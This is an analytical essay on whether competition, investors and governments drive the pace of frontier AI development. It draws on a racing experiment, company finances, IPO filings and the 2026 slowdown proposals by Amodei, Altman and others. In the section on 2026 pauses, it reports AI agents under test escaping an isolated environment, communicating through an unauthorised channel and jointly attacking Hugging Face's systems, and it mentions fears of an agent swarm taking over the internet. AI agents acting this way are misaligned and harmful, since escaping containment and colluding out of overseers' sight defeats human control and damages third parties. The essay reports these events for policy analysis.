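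In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points. If they tied, they split the prize.

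Players who won or tied could lose all their earnings if they had chosen Unsafe. The researchers set a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing their earnings.

Even at the highest setting, one unsafe choice was tempting. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, that choice turns a tie into a win, so the player has a 90 percent chance of the whole prize instead of a guaranteed half. Another player who expects this has reason to do the same.

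Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. Both predictions failed, and participants often chose Unsafe at every level of risk.

The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a player would choose it were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time. This estimate applies to players who were level with their rival and had just played safe.

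The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe showed no sign of becoming more careful as their lead grew.

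Fernández Domingos and Han say they found associations, not causes. A larger limitation is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. Without a group that developed the technology alone, the results can't show that having a rival made people act less safely, only that their choices were correlated with their rivals'. Participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas a real developer's accident could harm its competitors and the public.

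But copying can work in both directions. Players whose rival had just played Safe were more likely to switch to Safe. OpenAI's rival clause describes a similar strategy of starting out careful and relaxing if someone else does. In a simulation based on the experiment, starting with Safe and then copying the rival did best when the maximum risk was 90 percent, but starting with Unsafe and then copying did better at 60 percent.

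### Cause or excuse?

A rival can be a real reason to hurry and also a convenient excuse for what a company sacrifices. When competition left OpenAI short of time and staff in December 2025, its managers postponed advertising. In May 2024, they kept GPT-4o's launch date and squeezed the safety tests into less time. Both times, OpenAI chose what to cut. Taking another two weeks over GPT-4o might have lost the company some publicity, but it's hard to see how it would have lost its place at the frontier.

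If rivals force developers to hurry, a developer without close rivals should slow down. Google did this before ChatGPT, when it held back its chatbot, but safety may not have been the only reason. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to use a search engine, and Google made most of its money from search advertising.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. By its own account, Anthropic held Claude back while a release would have pushed the frontier forward, and released it after OpenAI had done so. As a new company with no customers, Anthropic also had less to lose by waiting.

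OpenAI's conduct around GPT-4 only partly fits the pressure claim. As the claim predicts, OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when no competitor had released anything as good, but by 2025, with several rivals close behind, it was giving testers days. However, it launched ChatGPT during the six months of GPT-4 testing, although no rival had a comparable chatbot on the market. It may have feared that one was coming. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's methods secret despite its lead.

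During GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's index, no newer OpenAI model beat it. The index doesn't show whether OpenAI was in less of a hurry or needed a year to build something better.

Developers have slowed down even with rivals close behind them, so "force" is too strong a word for the effect of competition. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It had adopted them after the break-in at Hugging Face, so a serious accident can evidently outweigh competition, at least for a while.

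### Did ChatGPT start the race?

OpenAI's claim to be under pressure is weaker if it created much of that pressure itself. ChatGPT alarmed Google, drew in investors and made chatbots a product that every large technology company wanted. People disagree about how much this sped up the arrival of powerful AI.

If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back and introduced its chatbot with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the boom would have started about three and a half months later, with a more capable model. GPT-4 would probably have alarmed Google just as much. On this view, ChatGPT brought the race forward by a few months at most, which is also roughly what Pichai's remark implies.

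Those who think the effect was larger argue that it compounds, because money and talent that arrive three months early help produce the next model early, and that model attracts more of both. The release also showed everyone that a simple chat window could turn a language model into a mass product, and nobody knows how long another company would have taken to show this.

The opposing argument is that the companies closest to the frontier already had enough money to work at nearly full speed for those few months, while the newcomers that ChatGPT attracted took much longer to have an effect. Launching a product three months early also doesn't bring every later discovery forward by three months, because research continues whether or not the public can use the results. This seems the stronger argument for the months between ChatGPT and GPT-4, but it is less convincing for the years afterwards,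 when developers bought much of their computing power with money the boom had attracted.

Because the boom began earlier, it also alerted legislators sooner. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, European legislators would have had three and a half months less to revise the AI Act and would have had to deal with a more capable model from the start.

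## How much of the speed comes from investors and governments?

The boom that followed ChatGPT gave developers a reason to hurry even when no particular rival is about to launch a model. They spend billions of dollars on a model before it earns anything, rent data centres years ahead, and rely on investors who expect rapid growth. The US government also wants them to stay ahead of China. If these pressures are strong enough, a chief executive who wants to slow down can't, and they explain the pace without any reference to legislators.

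Dean Ball made the financial part of this case in June 2026. According to *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026), Ball was the architect of President Trump's AI strategy and was working at OpenAI by July, so he isn't a neutral observer. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before it falls behind the frontier, competitors offer something similar, and margins shrink. He writes that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which a developer can make its finances work.

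Ball was objecting to government limits on who could use new models. He wrote that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve whatever 100 companies the government will allow.

### What a four-week delay costs

All the numbers in this example are invented, and a month means four weeks. A developer spends $2.5 billion on training a model. While the model leads, it earns $600 million a month after running costs. Four months after the planned launch date, a rival will release an equally good model, and price competition will cut this to $150 million a month. The developer will replace the model four months after that.

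| | On time | Four weeks late | Everyone four weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in the lead | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Months after the rival matches it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total margin | $3 billion | $2.4 billion | $3 billion |
| After training cost | $500 million profit | $100 million loss | $500 million profit |

Waiting alone costs the developer $600 million, or $150 million a week, because all four weeks of delay come out of the lucrative period rather than the lean one. If a common rule delayed the rival too, the developer would earn the same money four weeks later. At 10 percent annual interest, waiting four weeks for $3 billion costs about $23 million, less than a twentieth of the cost of waiting alone. Even the financial argument for speed therefore depends mostly on competition with rivals.

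The example exaggerates the loss because developers usually have an older model on sale, and customers keep paying for it during a delay. If the old model brought in $150 million in those four weeks, the delay would cost $450 million and the developer would still make a small profit.

A short window can also slow development. If the rival needed only two months to match the model, the developer would earn $2.1 billion, less than the training cost, and might decide not to train the model. Ball similarly argues that models anyone can download reduce the incentive to pay for the next expensive training run, though Chizhik lists Neil Chilson among the critics of this view. The need to recover costs therefore encourages a developer to release a finished model quickly, but may discourage it from starting the next one.

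### What the accounts show

Developers don't publish accounts for each model. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). The estimate covers everything OpenAI sold, including older models, between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

While GPT-5 was its flagship model, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing power to serve its users, many of whom paid nothing. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, and the gross profit of about $2 billion would have covered roughly 40 percent of that. But salaries, marketing and office costs used up the gross profit.

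These figures are unaudited estimates based largely on press reports. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can cleanly assign research spending to one model, so their choice of four months is only illustrative. Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The estimate supports Ball's claim that the window is short. It also suggests that a few weeks made little difference to whether GPT-5 paid for itself. Another four weeks at the same rate would have added about $440 million in gross profit, while the shortfall was $3 billion. Much of that $440 million would have come from existing ChatGPT subscribers even without GPT-5.

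OpenAI evidently relied on investors to fund its next models. Its leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Sevilla and colleagues point out that even a loss-making model attracts customers and helps a company raise money, because it demonstrates progress. In that case, a developer has to impress investors before the next fundraising round, whether or not the current model has recovered its cost.

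Amodei has defended such losses by treating each model as a separate business. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $2 billion the next year, while the company spends $10 billion on its successor. The model has made money, but the company loses $8 billion that year. Dubach objects in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that this defense holds only if the developer keeps a big enough lead to charge high prices. If a free model catches up within six months, the developer may never earn the $2 billion.

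By 2026, Anthropic's finances looked much healthier than OpenAI's had in 2025. Anthropic published a prospectus in October, before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the prospectus shows that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June, but still made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year. Interim figures like these are normally unaudited, although a US prospectus must include audited annual accounts.

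The third quarter offers a rough test of what happens when a developer falls behind. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic had a bad period because people disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47 percent from the previous quarter, to about $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. Revenue had grown much faster before, so falling behind may have cost Anthropic a lot of potential revenue, but it came nowhere near ruining the company.

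Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If a four-week delay had wiped out all its revenue at the third-quarter rate, the company would have lost about $5 billion, or 4 percent of that sum, and a late model would cost it far less. Anthropic had commercial reasons to release models early in 2026, but the need to recover training costs can't have forced it to release a model in one month rather than the next.

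Anthropic describes frequent releases as a necessity. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the filing is better evidence than a press release. However, remaining at the frontier is a goal Anthropic set for itself.

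The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters source who said that OpenAI gave investors a similar account, reporting faster growth after it launched GPT-6 Astra, with annualised revenue reaching $50 billion. That figure is unaudited, and OpenAI declined to comment.

### Bills that keep coming

Developers rent much of their computing power under multi-year contracts, and they can't easily cancel some of the largest ones. These contracts and the data centres behind them are the industry's biggest financial obligations.

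| Obligation | Amount | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | Company plans after first-quarter results, unaudited |
| OpenAI's cloud commitments as of December 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Press figure, unaudited |
| Anthropic's minimum purchases as of June 2026 | $265.6 billion | Prospectus, interim |
| All the computing deals named in Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 to 2036 | $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware's own sum |

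The OpenAI figure, from Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, is more than 100 times the company's 2025 revenue, though OpenAI doesn't have to pay it all at once. Estimates for Anthropic vary because the company blacked out its total. Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The sums near $800 billion mix fixed minimums with upper limits and estimates.

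The terms of Anthropic's contracts matter as much as their size. Anthropic could leave a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But it must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, regardless of how much it uses. Together, those minimums average about $2.2 billion a month over the contracts.

Anthropic's income is less certain, because many customers pay only for what they use. The company warns that slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once its suppliers deliver the capacity, about 1.5 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay its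 bills.

Anthropic doesn't necessarily have to keep *training* at full speed. The company uses a single pool of chips for research and customers, and says customers want more computing power than it has. If it stopped training its next model for six weeks, it could use many of the idle chips to serve them, and its revenue might even rise for a while. A long halt would be more dangerous, since customers would eventually move to better models. Under the contracts, a pause in training would hurt Anthropic only if it led to poor sales.

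The $725 billion puts less direct pressure on frontier developers than its size suggests. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power is used outside the top laboratories. A cloud company can earn money from a data centre by running an older model or another company's. Still, Google and Amazon benefit when Anthropic grows, because they have invested in it, sell it computing power and resell Claude. They also compete with it.

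### What shareholders can demand

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It priced its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale and a private placement with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised more than $107 billion, the most in any listing. Anthropic's seven founders received about $2 billion of this by selling some of their own shares.

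A listed company reports its results every quarter. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicted that public investors would demand growing earnings and wider margins. These investors might well object if Anthropic held back a finished model for two months of extra tests.

Shareholders couldn't outvote Anthropic's founders, who control a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most important matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* described this arrangement as "insulating its leaders from market forces". But shareholders can still sell. If the share price falls, Anthropic has to give up more of the company to raise the same amount of money, and its shares become less attractive to the researchers it wants to hire.

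Investors react quickly to financial news. Early in October, potential buyers thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, The Paypers reports. But with $131 billion in hand and more than $100 billion on the way, Anthropic could withstand a lower share price for longer than most companies.

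The timing of the public listing was also a choice. OpenAI had filed confidential papers for a listing in June but postponed the listing until 2027.

### Washington and Beijing

The US government's main reason for wanting speed is competition with China. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, calls for faster permits for data centres. In September 2026, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Ball also cites David Sacks' view that building AI infrastructure is essential to the US economy.

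*How the State Built This AI Moment*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, argues that governments had spent years promoting AI, contrary to the usual picture of them chasing a technology that surprised them. They had funded research, given companies tax breaks and written national strategies to get AI into use. Even the European Commission said its AI Act was meant to give people the confidence to adopt the technology. According to the essay, the story that law always lags behind technology keeps people from debating whether they want governments to promote AI at all.

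This complicates the critics' case, because elected governments wanted AI to advance quickly. Voters who dislike the result have reason to blame those governments as well as OpenAI. But direct public funding can't explain much of the recent pace. One of the essay's examples is a $140 million American programme for seven research institutes, about one five-thousandth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Permits and light regulation probably matter more now than grants.

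The US government has also slowed developers down. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that the Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two Anthropic models in late June 2026. During a months-long dispute, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk because Anthropic wouldn't allow some offensive military uses of its tools. If the government only wanted to beat China, it would have had little reason to obstruct one of the country's best developers.

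Voters can also obstruct the industry. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) says that AI arguably helped Democrats sceptical of data centres win the midterm elections that November. People can object to a data centre without a system card, because those living nearby can see it and ask about electricity bills.

Two American companies, Anthropic and Google, were competing for the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking in November 2026, which supports the view that Chinese developers mostly follow rather than force the pace. Anthropic has also accused them of copying. In a June letter to a Senate committee, it alleged that operators tied to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude and extract its reasoning and coding abilities, according to Contrary Research's *Token Costs Threaten Frontier Lab Dominance*.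 Anthropic had earlier made similar accusations involving DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Those allegations come from a competitor. If they are true, some of China's progress depends on American progress, and slowing frontier development in America would slow Chinese developers too. They could still catch up to the point where the Americans had stopped, and some may need less help than the accusations suggest. Chizhik reported in July that a Chinese model topped one of the hardest coding benchmarks at a fraction of Western prices. A developer that leads on such a benchmark isn't simply copying, though one benchmark is weak evidence of overall strength.

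A follower can also make a leader hurry without overtaking it. In the worked example, the developer's margin collapses when a rival matches its model, and a cheap Chinese model could do this as easily as an American one. This pressure helps explain why OpenAI would release a model in March rather than April, but it doesn't support the claim that a short American delay would give China the lead. For that to happen, Chinese developers would also have to be able to advance well beyond the best American models on their own.

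### Who created the pressure?

Critics reply that executives sought this money and promised speed in return. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. It then signed about $245 billion in new minimums, including leases, in the months when Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, as saying the company was asking investors "to fund a race". In the same filing, Anthropic admits that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and make them safe.

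According to thezvi, the prospectus also presents self-improving AI as the core of the business plan and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. People who buy shares on those terms can reasonably expect the company to pursue self-improving AI quickly.

A defender could answer that Anthropic has to buy computing power 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so if it buys too cautiously, it might have nothing to sell when customers arrive. Amodei can prepare for a fast industry even if he wants a slower one. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* accepts that the companies may sincerely want rules that bind their competitors too, but adds that warnings don't commit them to anything, whereas releasing models and preparing to go public do.

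The critics are right that much of the pressure is self-inflicted, and blaming investors is a poor excuse for someone who sought their money. But choosing to enter a race is different from choosing its effect on public debate. The imaginary chief executive who released her model in March because her investors' next payment depended on it must once have promised those investors growth. She may have wanted to build powerful AI, get rich or stop a less careful rival from winning. For the design claim to be true of her, she would also have had to want the money partly because it would let her act before legislators could vote.

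Anthropic's prospectus gives no sign that the company moves fast in order to stay ahead of regulation. It cites revenue and the need to stay at the frontier as reasons for frequent releases, and it lists changing regulation as a risk to the business. But lawyers check every line of a prospectus and would be unlikely to let a company say it was trying to move faster than Congress. A founder's private pitch to early investors would be more revealing.

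Spending commitments can also change what executives want from legislators. An executive who had no opinion about pre-release audits may come to oppose them after promising Google and Amazon $2.2 billion a month, because an audit could delay the sales needed to make those payments. Ball, for example, cited the cost of delay when he argued that the government shouldn't hold models back.

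## What do the pauses and slowdown proposals of 2026 show?

A developer that blames competition for its haste can show it is sincere by supporting a rule that slows everyone, or by slowing down to its own disadvantage. In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI did a little of both, while their companies kept releasing models.

### From the July letter to 30 November

By June, Anthropic had offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post scathing about the offer. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July likewise blamed competition for the pace of AI development.

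That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports.

OpenAI responded with several pauses. In August it began a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also dropped its plan to release Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame.

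On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reported that Altman agreed with him the same day and that Musk wrote that he was "right".

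President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Two more statements followed on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

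### What each proposal would bind

| | Limit on speed | Who would check | What happens to a company that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None | Company staff, an outside evaluator and a board committee | Nothing in law |
| Amodei's proposed law | A 60- to 90-day wait before a much better model helps build the next, plus capability thresholds | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Regulators could block training, internal use or release |
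| Altman and Brockman's proposal | A shared ceiling on capability, at a level not yet chosen | Not stated | Not stated |

The Accord is one page long. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. They promised to control what their models do, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for all of it. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the controls apply during training as well as after release, so they cover models the public never sees.

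However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company could pass every audit while doubling its pace of development, which fits Gan's expectation that the Accord won't slow the race.

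Amodei's proposed law would bind frontier companies much more tightly. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, they would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with much the same access as an employee, would check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Banks already work with supervisors of this kind. In June, Amodei asked for a government power to block releases, and he now wants regulators to be able to stop training and internal use too.

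Regulators could also stop a developer from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless its safeguards had improved to match. Amodei would leave a qualified agency to set those levels. He also proposes that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, much more capable model to help build the next frontier model, though it could use the new model for safety research during that time.

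Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so how much the wait delays their work depends on how much better the new model is. If research runs at speed *a* with the old model and speed *b* with the new one, a wait of *T* days sets the work back by *T*(1 − *a*/*b*) days. A 90-day wait delays the work by nine days if research with the old model is 90 percent as fast, and by 45 days if it is half as fast. The rule would therefore barely affect ordinary progress but would slow a sudden jump, when people would most need time to study the new model.

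### A limit that outsiders cannot measure

Altman and Brockman propose a ceiling that would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They want to base it mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but also on other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out the idea on 22 November.

A model reads a text and assigns a probability, *p*, to each token that could come next. OpenAI reports the average of −log *p* for the tokens that actually came next, so a lower score means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that solved open mathematics problems. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Pachocki expects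 more transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 percent, but doesn't know what they will be. Exame notes that this range is a projection, not the ceiling he wants.

OpenAI took its test text from its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. A rival that tested an equally good model on the rival's own code would get a different number. Pachocki also acknowledges that models can become more capable by reasoning longer, without improving their perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its model became much better at breaking into computers.

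Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Similarly, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters found Pachocki's essay didn't specify the safety milestone developers would have to reach before going further.

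Altman and Brockman write that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but their plan relies on an agreement between laboratories and gives governments no specific role. In September, Altman had said that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, so he hasn't rejected legislation. Still, a ceiling set by the industry would leave the most important decision with the companies. That arrangement fits the benefit claim better than anything in Amodei's proposed law.

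### What the restraint cost

A developer that gives up money or a lead provides better evidence of its motives than one that only asks for a slowdown. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January and said it might wait longer. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", given how close the American laboratories are to one another. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

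The actual loss is probably smaller, because smaller-scale work continues. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* (2026) reports that Amodei expects this work to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. In return for the lost time, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Better security protects the public from thieves who might misuse a model, but it also protects the company's most valuable property from competitors.

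Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm the delay. But the blog accepts that some part of the schedule changed. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

The delay didn't stop Anthropic from selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relays a Washington Post report that Anthropic and OpenAI had kept releasing advanced models after their leaders called for a slowdown. Amodei could answer that he had asked for slower growth in capability and had said that pacing doesn't mean halting progress. By 30 November,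 Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models while it improved its methods for detecting misuse.

Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, although some index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

An earlier decision probably set Anthropic back more. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The model was finished, and Anthropic could have sold it widely in those months. However, the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own.

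OpenAI's pauses interrupted more of its business. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to Brockman, the company had paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects to work on security. OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It hasn't put a figure on that cost, but it gave up the release of a flagship model, a sacrifice that outsiders can at least partly observe.

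OpenAI also had to stop its agents from carrying out another attack, which could have led to lawsuits and driven customers away. Its pauses are therefore weak evidence that it wanted to give the public more time. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

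Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Its pace shows why a company that slows down alone might fear falling behind, as the pressure claim predicts, but Anthropic slowed down anyway.

### Why fourteen days?

Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, with exceptions for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days. He described Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments and said the wait could become longer.

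A company under competitive pressure might well choose a short wait for itself and a long one for everyone. But the progress lost by waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. In the earlier example, where research with the old model is 90 percent as fast, Anthropic would lose 1.4 days of progress by waiting 14 days and nine by waiting 90. Nine days is much less than the six weeks it had already accepted. If research with the old model is only half as fast, the losses rise to seven days and 45 days. Anthropic may have chosen a short wait because it expects large improvements, or because it wants to test the rule before extending it. Outsiders can't tell which without its internal measurements.

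Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. The line between safety work and other work may be hard to enforce even with good intentions, because a better tool for finding software faults could improve both security and the next model's training.

### A request the government may refuse

Amodei risked little for Anthropic by calling for a law if he knew the law would not pass. In September, Trump was saying that the United States would not slow AI development. A chief executive could have asked the government for strict rules, gained a reputation for caution and continued as before.

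The request became riskier after the November elections. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that the new Democratic majority in Congress makes legislation more likely, although Trump can veto it. Amodei then became more specific. His September essay had called for limits on the pace of AI without giving a number, while his November essay proposed 60 to 90 days and a power to block training. Someone only bluffing would have had reason to become vaguer as the request became more likely to succeed.

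The details also make a bluff less likely. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to adopt stronger rules than the federal government's. Amodei adds that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A developer that wanted to avoid being bound by public decisions would probably ask for the opposite, as the lobbyists who backed the 2025 ban on state AI laws did.

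Amodei also connects slowing down with democracy. In September he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would allow more time for public deliberation. In the same essay, he says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers. He seems to have considered mainly what his own researchers would have done with the extra time. But legislators could have used it, because the European Union was then rewriting its AI Act to cover ChatGPT.

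Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. It also cites safety experts who think Amodei's rules would not stop the most dangerous advances.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In January he said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined. The two statements are compatible if he now means a pause that leaves China out, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would support one that included everyone. Anthropic put self-improving AI at the centre of its business plan in its prospectus, so it has a commercial interest in a speed limit rather than a ban.

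### Are the companies digging a moat?

David Sacks had dismissed Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture that would favour large laboratories over small developers. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), spoke of "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers that keep competitors away from a company's customers.

Freedom Bunker quotes a related objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He thinks that if rules apply only to companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss how to make the officials who would control it trustworthy.

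Amodei's November plan answers part of Sacks's charge, because the law would apply only to frontier companies. A business that adapts a small model for dentists wouldn't need an embedded evaluator. A newcomer would face the extra costs only as it approached the frontier, and one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues argued that training costs matter far more there.

The waiting period would also be an odd way to protect a lead, because it would most disadvantage a developer that had just made a large advance, while letting its rivals work on catching up. OpenAI's ceiling could similarly keep a leader from advancing until others caught up. A leader that expected to be overtaken might still favor such a rule, but one that expected to stay ahead would lose a lot under it.

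Le Pogam's worry about who writes the rules is harder to answer. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has tested its own models with the measure it recommends to everyone. Rules based on these practices would favor both companies over a competitor with different methods, even if the rules were sensible. Congress would need advice from people with no stake in the result, but those people have less access to the models.

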